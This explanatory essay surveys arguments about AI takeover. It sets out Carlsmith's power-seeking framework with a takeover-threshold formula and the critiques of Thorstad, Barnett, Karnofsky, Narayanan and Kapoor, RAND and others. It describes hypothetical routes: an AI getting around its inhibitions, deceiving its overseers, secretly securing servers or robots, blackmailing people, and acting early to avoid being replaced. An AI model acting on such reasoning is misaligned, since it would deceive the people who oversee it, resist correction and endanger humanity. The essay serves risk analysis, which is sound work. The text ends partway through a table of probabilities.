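Premise 3 relies on instrumental convergence. Bostrom's extreme example is an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It makes one, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make some spares. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive. The AI's motive for taking over the world is so weak that it would do so only if there were practically no downside.

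He also describes why an AI with goals might still not want to take over. The takeover might damage the world so much that it would no longer be worth having. A person might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not want one they could take only by bombing it to ruins. The AI might also have several goals, some of which a takeover would set back. Someone who wanted to spend the week with their family and make a paperclip wouldn't leave home for a month of hacking to make the paperclip more certain.

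Defenders can answer both examples by assuming the AI is more powerful. Perhaps it could take the kingdom without damaging it, or conquer the world without leaving its family. But each answer requires a stronger version of premise 2.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) attacks this part of the argument most directly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that "power would help most agents achieve their goals" doesn't imply that most agents will pursue power, let alone that they will pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. He says more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

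Thorstad's bank robber faces no risk of failure, so premise 2 doesn't answer the example. The argument also needs an AI that is more than slightly misaligned. Thorstad imagines one that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, a misaligned goal that gives it little reason to overthrow anyone. For the argument to work, the AI must care far too little about people losing control of their future, or want something else so much that getting it outweighs that loss.

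Thorstad questions whether training would produce such an AI. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. It refused, explaining that its aim was to reduce suffering. He takes this as a sign that capable AIs will not follow a badly worded goal at all costs.

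The reply shows that the model understood the moral objection, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence that an AI would act on that understanding when it had a real chance to gain from ignoring it. Thorstad has a better point about the known cases in which AIs learned the wrong goal. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. It was a very simple system, and none of the cases he knows comes close to the degree of misalignment that a takeover argument needs.

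Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most possible goals favour keeping one's options open, which would give AIs a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown. Thorstad argues that the best-known of these theorems doesn't show that AIs would go to catastrophic lengths. Carlsmith raises a simpler doubt, which he first heard from Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging car parts don't make a working car, but a new car will probably start because the factory doesn't arrange the parts at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, and Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether they can choose carefully enough.

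### Inhibitions and the fear of failure

An inhibition, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI's objection to something it would have to do to gain power, such as lying or killing. According to premise 4, a powerful enough AI will get around its inhibitions. An AI with a strict rule against lying might find statements that mislead people without counting as lies under the definition it has learned. If it had a rule against killing, it might design a second AI without that rule. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because blocking one plan leads the AI to the most similar plan that remains open.

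Developers can't solve this by forbidding nearly everything, since an AI with too many inhibitions would be useless. But Carlsmith suspects the problem may not be so hard in practice if developers have good control over which inhibitions an AI gets. They could give it rules against deceiving, manipulating, hacking, doing anything its overseers would object to, and taking over. A plan that all of these rules failed to block would have to be rather unusual. Premise 4 is therefore most convincing if the AI has an enormous number of routes to takeover, or if developers can shape its inhibitions only crudely.

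Premise 5 is simpler. Classic arguments for AI takeover rarely include the downside of failure, because they rest on the assumption that the AI would almost certainly win.

### The takeover threshold

Carlsmith turns the AI's choice into a comparison between its favourite takeover plan and its best peaceful option. Five factors matter, the same ones that the employee tempted to rob her company had to weigh:

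- **Satisfaction:** how much the AI values its best peaceful option.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover.
- **Inhibition:** how much it objects to what it would have to do to get there.
- **Chance of success:** how likely it thinks the plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure:** how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be.

He doesn't put these into a formula. The one below is a simplification of his framework, and not his own. Let *B* be the value of the best peaceful option, *S* the value of success, *F* the value of failure, *c* the cost of violating inhibitions on the way to success, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is then worth *p*(*S* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F* to the AI. If *S* − *c* is greater than *F*, the AI prefers the attempt when

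*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *c* − *F*)

The right-hand side is the takeover threshold, the chance of success above which the AI would rather try than accept its best peaceful option. The top of the fraction is what the AI would lose by trying and failing. The bottom is how much better it would be to succeed than to fail. The numbers in these examples are arbitrary:

| The AI | *S* | *F* | *B* | *c* | Takeover threshold |
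|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is almost content with peace | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99% |
| Gets half of what it wants from peace | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Also has moderate inhibitions | 100 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Has no inhibitions but dreads failure | 100 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 75% |
| Gets almost nothing from peace | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| Has strong inhibitions | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 125%, so it never tries |

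If each of these AIs had a 99.9% chance of success, all but the last would attempt a takeover, despite their very different motives. The last might also try if it found a route it minded less. If that route reduced *c* from 60 to 10, the AI's threshold would fall from 125% to about 56%. This is a simple version of the classic argument, in which premise 2 accounts for both the high chance of success and the more acceptable route.

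At a 60% chance of success, only two of the six AIs would try to take over: the one that gets half of what it wants from peace and has no inhibitions, and the one that gets almost nothing from peace. Whether an AI tries at these odds depends on its motives, and knowing only that it would like to run the world is not enough to predict whether it would act.

Capability can't overcome every objection to takeover, though. An AI that dislikes lying can choose a route that doesn't require it, but every successful takeover ends with humanity losing control. If the AI dislikes that outcome, *S* itself is lower, and once *S* is below *B*, the AI won't prefer takeover even if success is certain. Developers who could reliably instil this objection would not have to anticipate every route, which is one reason the strong thesis needs a separate argument about goals.

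The formula counts inhibitions only when the attempt succeeds, but an AI that hates lying would presumably mind having lied even if it lost. If inhibitions count whether it wins or loses, the threshold in the third example rises from 62.5% to 70%. "Peace" may also include waiting for better odds, so an AI might hold back because it expects to be stronger next year. The formula also leaves out that the AI acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. An overconfident AI could try too early and give people a warning.

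### When takeover is hard

The paperclip example shows how quickly the argument weakens without premise 2. Carlsmith considers a takeover attempt with even a 1% chance of ending with the AI switched off and its paperclip destroyed. An AI that was already 99.9% sure it had made a paperclip would not make the attempt, because it would need a better than 99.9% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

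The number of routes to takeover also matters. If an AI could take over only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, developers would know which behaviour to train against. Fairly crude training that punishes obvious examples of bad behaviour might then be enough.

Carlsmith separates methods that change what an AI wants from those that change what it can do. He thinks safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes, either making an AI so trustworthy that it could safely have any amount of power, or restricting it so tightly that its motives don't matter. Societies use both kinds of method to prevent crime, making theft difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong.

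Combining better security with a more attractive peaceful option could also deter an AI that has a 60% chance of success and would attempt takeover only if that chance were above 50%. Better security alone might cut the chance to 45%, or a more attractive peaceful option alone might raise the threshold to 65%. Smaller changes in both would also be enough, such as a chance of 54% and a threshold of 56%.

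This doesn't show that weaker AIs are safe. In the LessWrong comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says he knows of no very clean argument for expecting these AIs to seek power in harmful ways. The remaining argument is mostly a list of difficulties in controlling them, which becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier.

One reader there is more pessimistic and expects AIs to place almost no value on their best peaceful option, because their goals will have practically nothing in common with ours. People might promise an AI a share of the future for its help, but this reader doubts they could make the offer credible. If people tried to steer an AI towards peaceful plans, it would probably choose ones that looked harmless but improved its position.

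If that reader is right, an AI's threshold for attempting a takeover may be very low, and it could try before anything like premise 2 was true. But an AI that tries as soon as it has a 2% chance will fail 49 times out of 50. Unless it can wait for better odds, we should expect failed attempts by weaker AIs, and people could learn from those.

### War or trade

Matthew Barnett, one of the book's critics, objected to the classic argument in his July 2024 comments on Carlsmith's essay. He agrees that AIs may become more capable than people and may have different values, but he doesn't see why they would go to war. An AI that wanted paperclips, he argues, could campaign for the right to own what it earns, sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. War is expensive and wasteful by comparison. Everyone whose plans it would ruin, including other AIs, has a reason to fight back, and an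 AI that loses may be shut down.

A few months earlier, Barnett had described the peaceful future he expects, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, an online thread he began in 2020. He compares AIs to genetically engineered people who are much smarter than everyone else. He would expect such people to pursue careers within existing institutions rather than overthrow the government, and he expects AIs with legal rights to do much the same. Since trade benefits both sides, the rest of humanity might even end up better off.

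Barnett's opponents may answer that powerful agents with different values always have a reason to seize power from each other. Barnett thinks this proves too much, because his own values differ at least somewhat from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. The example is a fair answer to the claim that different values alone lead to war, but it is less useful against premise 2, because no person has ever been able to conquer everyone else easily.

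Erich Grunewald, another commenter on the essay, brought up the Neanderthals, who died out even though violence also had downsides for the modern humans who competed with them, no single human was in charge, and trade was presumably possible. Barnett replied that this shows only that a more capable population sometimes displaces another. He was arguing against the stronger claim that it will do so by default unless it shares the other's values. He also doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans.

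Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, saw no conflict between Barnett's objection and Carlsmith's framework. On his reading, if the worry is about violent takeover, Barnett is saying that an AI's best peaceful option may be very good, which means a high *B* in the formula. On LessWrong, a reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* went further and said that Barnett was really denying premise 2, since a takeover isn't "very easy" if the AI has to fight a war that would use up a lot of resources and that it might lose.

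Barnett answered that a takeover can be easy without being worthwhile. An AI might calculate that conquering the world would leave it one paperclip worse off. He also argued that as war gets easier, the gains from it may shrink relative to the gains from compromise. That could happen if an AI strong enough to win could negotiate better terms.

When success is certain, the AI compares *S* − *c* with *B*, so Barnett is right only if peace is worth at least as much to the AI as conquest, after allowing for its inhibitions. Suppose that trade would bring the AI a tenth of the world's resources, that failure is worth nothing to it and that it has no inhibitions. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, its threshold is only 10%, or 20% if the war would destroy half of everything. An AI that cares less about each additional unit has more reason to trade. If value rises with the square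 root of resources and the war destroys nothing, the threshold is about 32%. If a tenth of the world would satisfy the AI completely, the threshold is 100%.

Barnett's objection is strong for an AI with modest wants and much weaker for one that always wants more. It also assumes that people let AIs own things. An AI without legal rights, whose developers plan to retrain it next month, may fare very badly if it stays peaceful. People could improve its prospects under peace by granting it rights, but the AI would have to trust them not to take those rights back.

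Peaceful gains may also leave people with little influence. Cotton-Barratt imagines AIs legally acquiring almost everything, deciding that humans use too many resources, and legally reducing humanity to a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett thinks a fair and lawful transfer of power would be much better than a violent one, and not very bad in itself, because AIs could have rich lives that matter as much as ours. Cotton-Barratt accepts that AIs might deserve rights, but thinks people are still responsible for what kind of AIs they create, as they would be for how they raised children who were certain to become extremely influential.

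### How fast one system pulls ahead

A decisive strategic advantage depends on how strong the opposition is, so capability is the crux of takeover only if one system gets far enough ahead before others can respond.

*AGI Ruin* gives AlphaZero as an example of rapid progress. This game-playing program surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and Yudkowsky concludes that AI won't necessarily advance slowly enough for people to react. But a program can practise Go millions of times, with the rules determining who won each game, and an AI can't practise taking over the world that way. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about using an AI to destroy the world's advanced chips, which nobody could try and fail to do a thousand times without being noticed. Learning a game quickly is therefore only weak evidence that an AI could seize power quickly.

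He also says that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He uses this to explain why the leader can't make everyone safe by holding back. The two-year gap is also a rough estimate of how long the first dangerous AI might have no equals. That is plenty of time if a takeover requires a few weeks of planning and hacking, but perhaps not if the AI has to build an industrial base in secret.

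A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose that the abilities of the leading AI and its rivals double at the same regular rate, and that the rivals are six months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outpace the rest of the world. For a six-month lead to produce that large a gap, productivity would have to double about every two weeks.

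This argument treats ability as a single quantity, but it isn't one. Supporters of Yudkowsky's thesis would say that one idea beyond the reach of every weaker system could matter more than any amount of extra productivity. Critics would reply that the idea still has to work in a world full of systems that are nearly as capable.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because the superintelligence wouldn't arrive in the world as it is now. Its developers would have slightly weaker AIs that had already worked hard on improving security, testing the monitoring systems and looking for ways it might escape. Other companies' AIs would be improving quickly as well. He also isn't sure how much of an advantage real superintelligence would give over many fast,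 easily copied AIs that were only somewhat better than people.

Carlsmith does concede a large point to Yudkowsky. Suppose a barely superintelligent AI arrived in the world of early 2025, under reasonably competent supervision and unable to improve itself further. Carlsmith's best guess is that it would still get through the available defences easily, and that several routes to takeover would then become plausible. His hope of avoiding that situation depends on using other AIs to strengthen the world first, and those AIs may have dangerous goals of their own.

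Defenders also can't respond until they notice something, so an AI that prepares in secret gains time even if its rivals are close behind. If it is caught early, it loses most of the advantage of a fast start. Judging whether an AI could take over therefore requires some view about how long it could stay hidden, as well as about how fast AI will progress.

Part of the disagreement over the 2025 book comes from different views about how fast AI will improve. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, published that November, Carlsmith replies to one of the book's central arguments. He agrees that strange motivations would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, and adds that even small flaws in human-like motivations could be disastrous in such an AI. But he doesn't think people need to build that kind of AI. He is less worried about AIs of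 intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the work of making later ones safe. That plan requires a period when AIs are good enough to be useful but can't easily take over, and the period could be short if AI improves very fast.

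## Whether superior intelligence is enough to carry out the final step

Many critics accept that AIs may come to think much better than people, but doubt that this would make a takeover easy. They think the hardest part would be execution. An AI with an excellent plan still has no army, factory or power station until it gains control of one, and the people who own those things may resist.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

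One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could invent technology to get around the problem. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI emails orders to molecule-making laboratories so that it can develop nanotechnology, which here means machines built molecule by molecule. Without revealing that it is an AI, it bribes or persuades someone to combine the molecules, which form a microscopic factory that builds better machines. Those machines run on sunlight, copy themselves from ordinary materials, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

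These machines would serve as a weapon and also replace human industry, because they would gather their own energy and build other machines. An AI with only a weapon could kill its opponents but would still need their power stations, whereas this single invention would give it resources, victory and lasting control.

The example works as a lower bound only if physics allows such machines, and Yudkowsky thinks detailed studies have already shown that it does. Similarly, a tourist who knows of a one-hour bus to the airport can be sure that a well-informed local could get there at least as fast, but only if the bus really runs.

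Scientists disagree about whether physics allows molecular machines that could build things atom by atom. The best-known studies are by the engineer Eric Drexler, who calculated how such machines might perform in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to put single atoms where a designer wanted them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build things precisely.

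Cells show that tiny machines can run on sunlight and copy themselves, but not that anyone could build sturdier ones to specification. They also don't show that such machines could make the computers an AI would need to keep running without people.

Even if nanotechnology is physically possible, the AI still has to design it. Yudkowsky himself says that making a million failed attempts at building it would be impractical. The AI would therefore have to carry over skills from tasks that are easier to practice, and get the design nearly right before building much.

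He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and that they stopped raising this objection after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. This is good evidence that people are bad at guessing which problems need enormous computation. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a comparable collection of working nanomachines.

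If the design needs many experiments, thinking faster shortens only part of the work. Suppose human researchers would need ten years, six for thinking and four for waiting on experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the six years to about two days, but the project would still take four years unless the AI needed fewer experiments or could run many at once.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need fewer experiments than human scientists do. In theory, each yes-or-no experiment can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty perfectly chosen ones could pick out the right design from a million, provided it is among them. Real experiments fall far short of this because their results are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities evenly. Still, human scientists are probably a long way from the limit, and nobody knows how much closer a superintelligence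 could get.

If the example fails, an AI may still be able to take over, but defenders of the argument lose the one well-known route that would end its dependence on human industry within days or weeks. The other routes depend on ordinary machines, which take longer to build and are harder to hide.

### Is conquest like chess?

Defenders of the argument can appeal to the chess comparison, in which a beginner knows that a strong program will win without knowing how. It would be unfair to demand the winning moves from them, since anyone who could supply those would play as well as the program. But besides differing in what each side starts with, conquest lacks three features of chess: the players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a move takes effect as soon as a player makes it.

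The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess in this way. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they compare AI with teams that have good data and simple computer tools. They suspect these teams already come close to the "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the available information.

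Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if their forecasts were already as accurate as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people get much of their ability from tools as well as biology, and that better AI will make human forecasters better too.

That answer is reasonable for elections but weaker for forecasting a hostile AI, because people who use an AI to predict what AIs will do have to trust the one they are using. Limits on an AI's ability to persuade may not protect people much either. An AI that can't talk most people into harming themselves might need the help of only a few hundred, and it could pay them.

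Other limits apply to any mind. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, questions the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. It considers a mind with any amount of computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, because anything that mind can't do is also impossible for a weaker one.

Predicting chaotic systems is a good candidate. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *L*, too large for the forecast to be useful, after

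*t* = *d* × log₂(*L* / *e*) days

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 more. No amount of intelligence can remove this limit, because the measurements don't contain the information needed to forecast further.

A takeover plan that depended on how thousands of people would react over several years might fail because those reactions are so hard to predict. But an AI doesn't have to predict everything in advance, and its opponents can't do so either. It can cope with a good deal of chaos if it keeps watching events and correcting its plan, as human generals and politicians do. To do this, it has to see what is happening and be able to respond, which is harder for an AI in hiding.

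### Winning by numbers

A takeover might not require superior intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs no more intelligent than people could win by outnumbering them.

Training an AI costs far more than running it. Karnofsky borrows estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that around 2036 somebody trains the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer. Training takes about 10³⁰ basic computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that trained the AI would therefore be enough for

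10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

Karnofsky estimates that the AI's owner could reuse the computing power that trained it to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. His estimate may be well off, but if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be 30 million of them.

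He asks readers to imagine a population of that size on another planet, made up of highly skilled people who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

Karnofsky agrees that people's ability to switch off the AIs' servers would make things harder for the AIs, so he thinks they would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might recruit people to rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to humans. They might fake the records of a company's data centre so that it seemed to be doing its normal work. Or they might make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries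 today.

Keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't necessarily help prevent a takeover. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Most of the world's computers would be available to rent or break into, so a single escaped AI could copy itself many times with little competition.

Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. Even then, 300 million AIs working remotely could write software, trade shares and design weapons, but they would have to buy, steal or build every machine they used in the physical world. His argument makes takeover less dependent on one brilliant invention, but it requires more time and many more transactions that somebody might notice. He expects warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from quiet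 to open fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. A guard who holds the key can have more power than a much cleverer prisoner. Narayanan and Kapoor think power determines the effects of a technology, and that talk of "superintelligence" hides the difference between the two. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes, they expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

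*AI as Normal Technology* argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying its replacement are well known. The paper therefore concludes that an AI that improves itself is unlikely to become a superintelligence in the sense that takeover arguments need.

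Some of these limits would hardly slow a takeover. An AI that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for the computer's owner to be trained or for the law to change. Other limits apply to everyone. Stealing a factory doesn't increase the total number of factories, and building a new one involves delays, such as waiting for concrete to set, that no plan can eliminate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard. Slow adoption therefore gives only limited reassurance. If they are wrong about control, an AI might gradually receive power from people who find it useful, like the clever chimpanzees in Carlsmith's analogy.

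### An AI that still needs people

Yudkowsky imagines an AI takeover in which everyone falls dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts argues that if this happened in a world like ours, the AI would soon die as well.

AIs run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. They also need chips, which last about five to seven years and come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step depends on a few companies, spread over several countries. Engineers learned much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

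A superintelligence might work all this out for itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of its answers without testing them, and that its tests would be easier to spot than its intentions. Researchers may struggle to tell whether an AI is lying about its goals, but they would probably notice if it started making its own chips. The AI could instead force or persuade the existing workers to carry on, but it would then need the cooperation of many specialists around the world, which is much harder to get than the help of a few people it chose.

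This argument assumes that the AI cares about the long term. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might kill everyone and not mind being destroyed, since some people commit murder and then suicide.

One reader objected that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. This reader thought the argument overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's position. For example, an AI that could get by on 1% of the world's chips could keep the rest as spares. If stored chips kept well, it might then have decades rather than years to learn how to make new ones. The power supply is more urgent, because the spare chips are useless without it.

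### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team of three examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find such a scenario.

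They studied three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the findings from the report:

| Route | Finding | What the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | A role in launch decisions, the ability to deceive those who make them, or unauthorised control |
| Engineered disease | Possible; the team couldn't say how likely | Human helpers or capable robots, and a way to reach isolated survivors |
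| Deliberate global warming | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Control of manufacturing on a large scale, and the ability to hide it |

Humanity is difficult to wipe out mainly because people are so numerous and live in so many places. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to keep working after society had collapsed. The report adds that an AI could combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

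Whichever route it took, the AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take its time over anything else it wanted to do. The Observatory also sees no reason an AI would limit itself to the three routes RAND chose.

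Takeover doesn't require anyone to die, so the Observatory is right that extinction is the wrong test for it. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI would need robots, human collaborators or some other force to make people obey after they surrendered. One commenter on the reply wanted a concrete example of a strategy RAND had missed, and the Observatory calls such scenarios speculative.

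Keeping people alive would help the AI with its maintenance problem, since they could go on running the power stations. It would also leave the AI dependent on people who might strike, sabotage the machines or revolt.

### When robots can replace the workers

An AI may be fairly likely to reach a point where it could destroy human industry but not replace it, because destruction is often easier than construction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that some new technologies look much easier to use as weapons than to defend against.

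An AI that depends on people to run the power stations could blackmail them, but its threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would also destroy the AI. The threat becomes more credible if the AI is about to be shut down anyway. Even so, blackmail doesn't amount to takeover, because people who gave in would still be running the power stations and could look for a way to get rid of the AI.

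Robots would gradually change this:

| What the robots can do | What happens to the AI without people |
|---|---|
| Very little without human help | It stops when the electricity does |
| Run and repair power stations and data centres | It survives until it runs out of chips and other parts |
| Make robots, power equipment and chips from raw materials | It can survive and grow |

The last row requires a complete industry. A robot factory that makes 99% of its own parts still stops if the remaining 1% are chips from a plant that no longer works. Robots would also need the skills to do the work. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands that could do a chip engineer's work, but they would still have to learn the job. AIs may have an advantage, because once one robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy the software to all the others.

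Once the industry is complete, how fast it doubles matters more than its starting size. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about thirteen years if the number doubles every year and thirteen months if it doubles every month. Starting with ten times as many robots saves only about three doublings.

An AI with a complete robot industry could survive without people, so switching off the human-run grid would no longer stop it. It would also have less reason to keep people alive as workers. A takeover at this stage could therefore be easier for the AI and more dangerous for people.

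The AI may not have to build this industry in secret. Karnofsky expects people to put AIs in charge of robots and weapons because it is profitable, and he suggests that AIs could help people manufacture robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take control of them. This weakens the argument that an AI's tests would give it away. An AI that a company had put in charge of a chip plant could learn to make chips openly, without causing the alarm that secret chipmaking would if discovered.

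An AI's dependence on human workers is therefore strong protection against a sudden takeover today, but people may remove that protection themselves by automating the work. They can see this coming more easily than a change in an AI's goals, since they can count the robots and check how many human workers a chip plant still needs.

### Defeating countries that have nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted to dominate the world by force would have to deal with them. Most work on this problem is about states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They set out what that assumption would require, without defending it.

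Above all, the leading state would have to neutralise its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A weaker state can deter a stronger one even if it would lose a war between them. Katzke and Futerman give the example that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by making some of their weapons hard to destroy in a surprise attack. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to such "highly survivable" systems, because they remove the incentive to strike first.

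Disabling every warhead in a country's arsenal would require very high reliability. If a country has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, three would survive on average. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of disabling all 300. To have a 95% chance of disabling them all, it would need about a 99.98% chance of disabling each one. The chances might not be independent, because a single flaw in a command system could disable every warhead. But an attacker who was wrong about the flaw might face all 300.

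The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up or to act before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think rivals might attack the project's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader's AI would also have to outmatch the rivals' AIs and every plausible coalition of armies and AIs.

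In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) express the nuclear requirement a little differently. They say the leader has to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even if only one country had powerful AI, it would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers at RAND considered six ways AI might start a major war and judged all of them unlikely, partly because nuclear deterrence discourages aggression.

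These findings don't transfer directly to an AI acting for itself. Deterrence works on an attacker who has something to lose and whom the victim can find. An AI that needed human power stations would have a great deal to lose in a nuclear war, even if it cared nothing for the people who died. An AI with its own robots in many remote places would have less to lose. If it also ran on servers in several countries, including the victim's, it wouldn't be clear whom the victim should retaliate against.

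An AI attempting a takeover may not need to attack a nuclear power. In Karnofsky's scenario, a government could protect the AIs, and other countries' fear of nuclear war would then help keep the AIs safe. AIs already in use in the armed forces might also be able to block an order to retaliate. Careful governments could prevent that by keeping AI out of their launch systems, which is much simpler than making AI trustworthy.

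A state that hoped to use superintelligence against its rivals would also have to keep control of it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the sudden progress required for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.

### Which obstacles would last

Some of these objections rule out particular versions of takeover, but none rules it out altogether. If the machines in Yudkowsky's example are physically impossible, no AI could ever take over by building them, but it could still use ordinary robots. Chaos also sets a permanent limit, but only on plans that depend on detailed long-range predictions. The need for experiments makes every route slower, but doesn't make any of them impossible.

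An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human workers could not achieve a lasting victory. An AI with long-term goals therefore has a strong reason to wait until robots can do all the work.

Nuclear deterrence could last much longer if countries keep weapons that an AI can't disable and the AI still has something they can destroy. It protects against open attack much better than against an AI that gains influence from within. The outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could also last, but only if people choose to keep them, for example by refusing to let AIs run factories without human staff. Competitors who allowed this might produce goods more cheaply.

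An obstacle that only delays takeover can still stop a particular AI. If its developers plan to replace it next year, it can't wait ten years for a robot industry. It can attempt takeover early and risk failure, cooperate, or hope that its successors will share its goals. The last option is the most troubling for its developers, because an AI that helps to train its successor may be able to pass its goals on.

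## How the steps compare in probability estimates

Several philosophers and forecasters have estimated probabilities for the stages of the AI takeover argument. These probabilities are subjective, meaning they express how confident a person is. Nobody can check them against past takeovers, but they help identify the stages that people doubt most.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known figures are in the 2021 report by Carlsmith. He estimated the chance that each of his six premises would come true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had:

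| Premise | Probability | Share of the improbability |
|---|---|---|
| Building: people can make AIs that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring it, at a price someone would pay | 65% | 15% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to make them | 80% | 8% |
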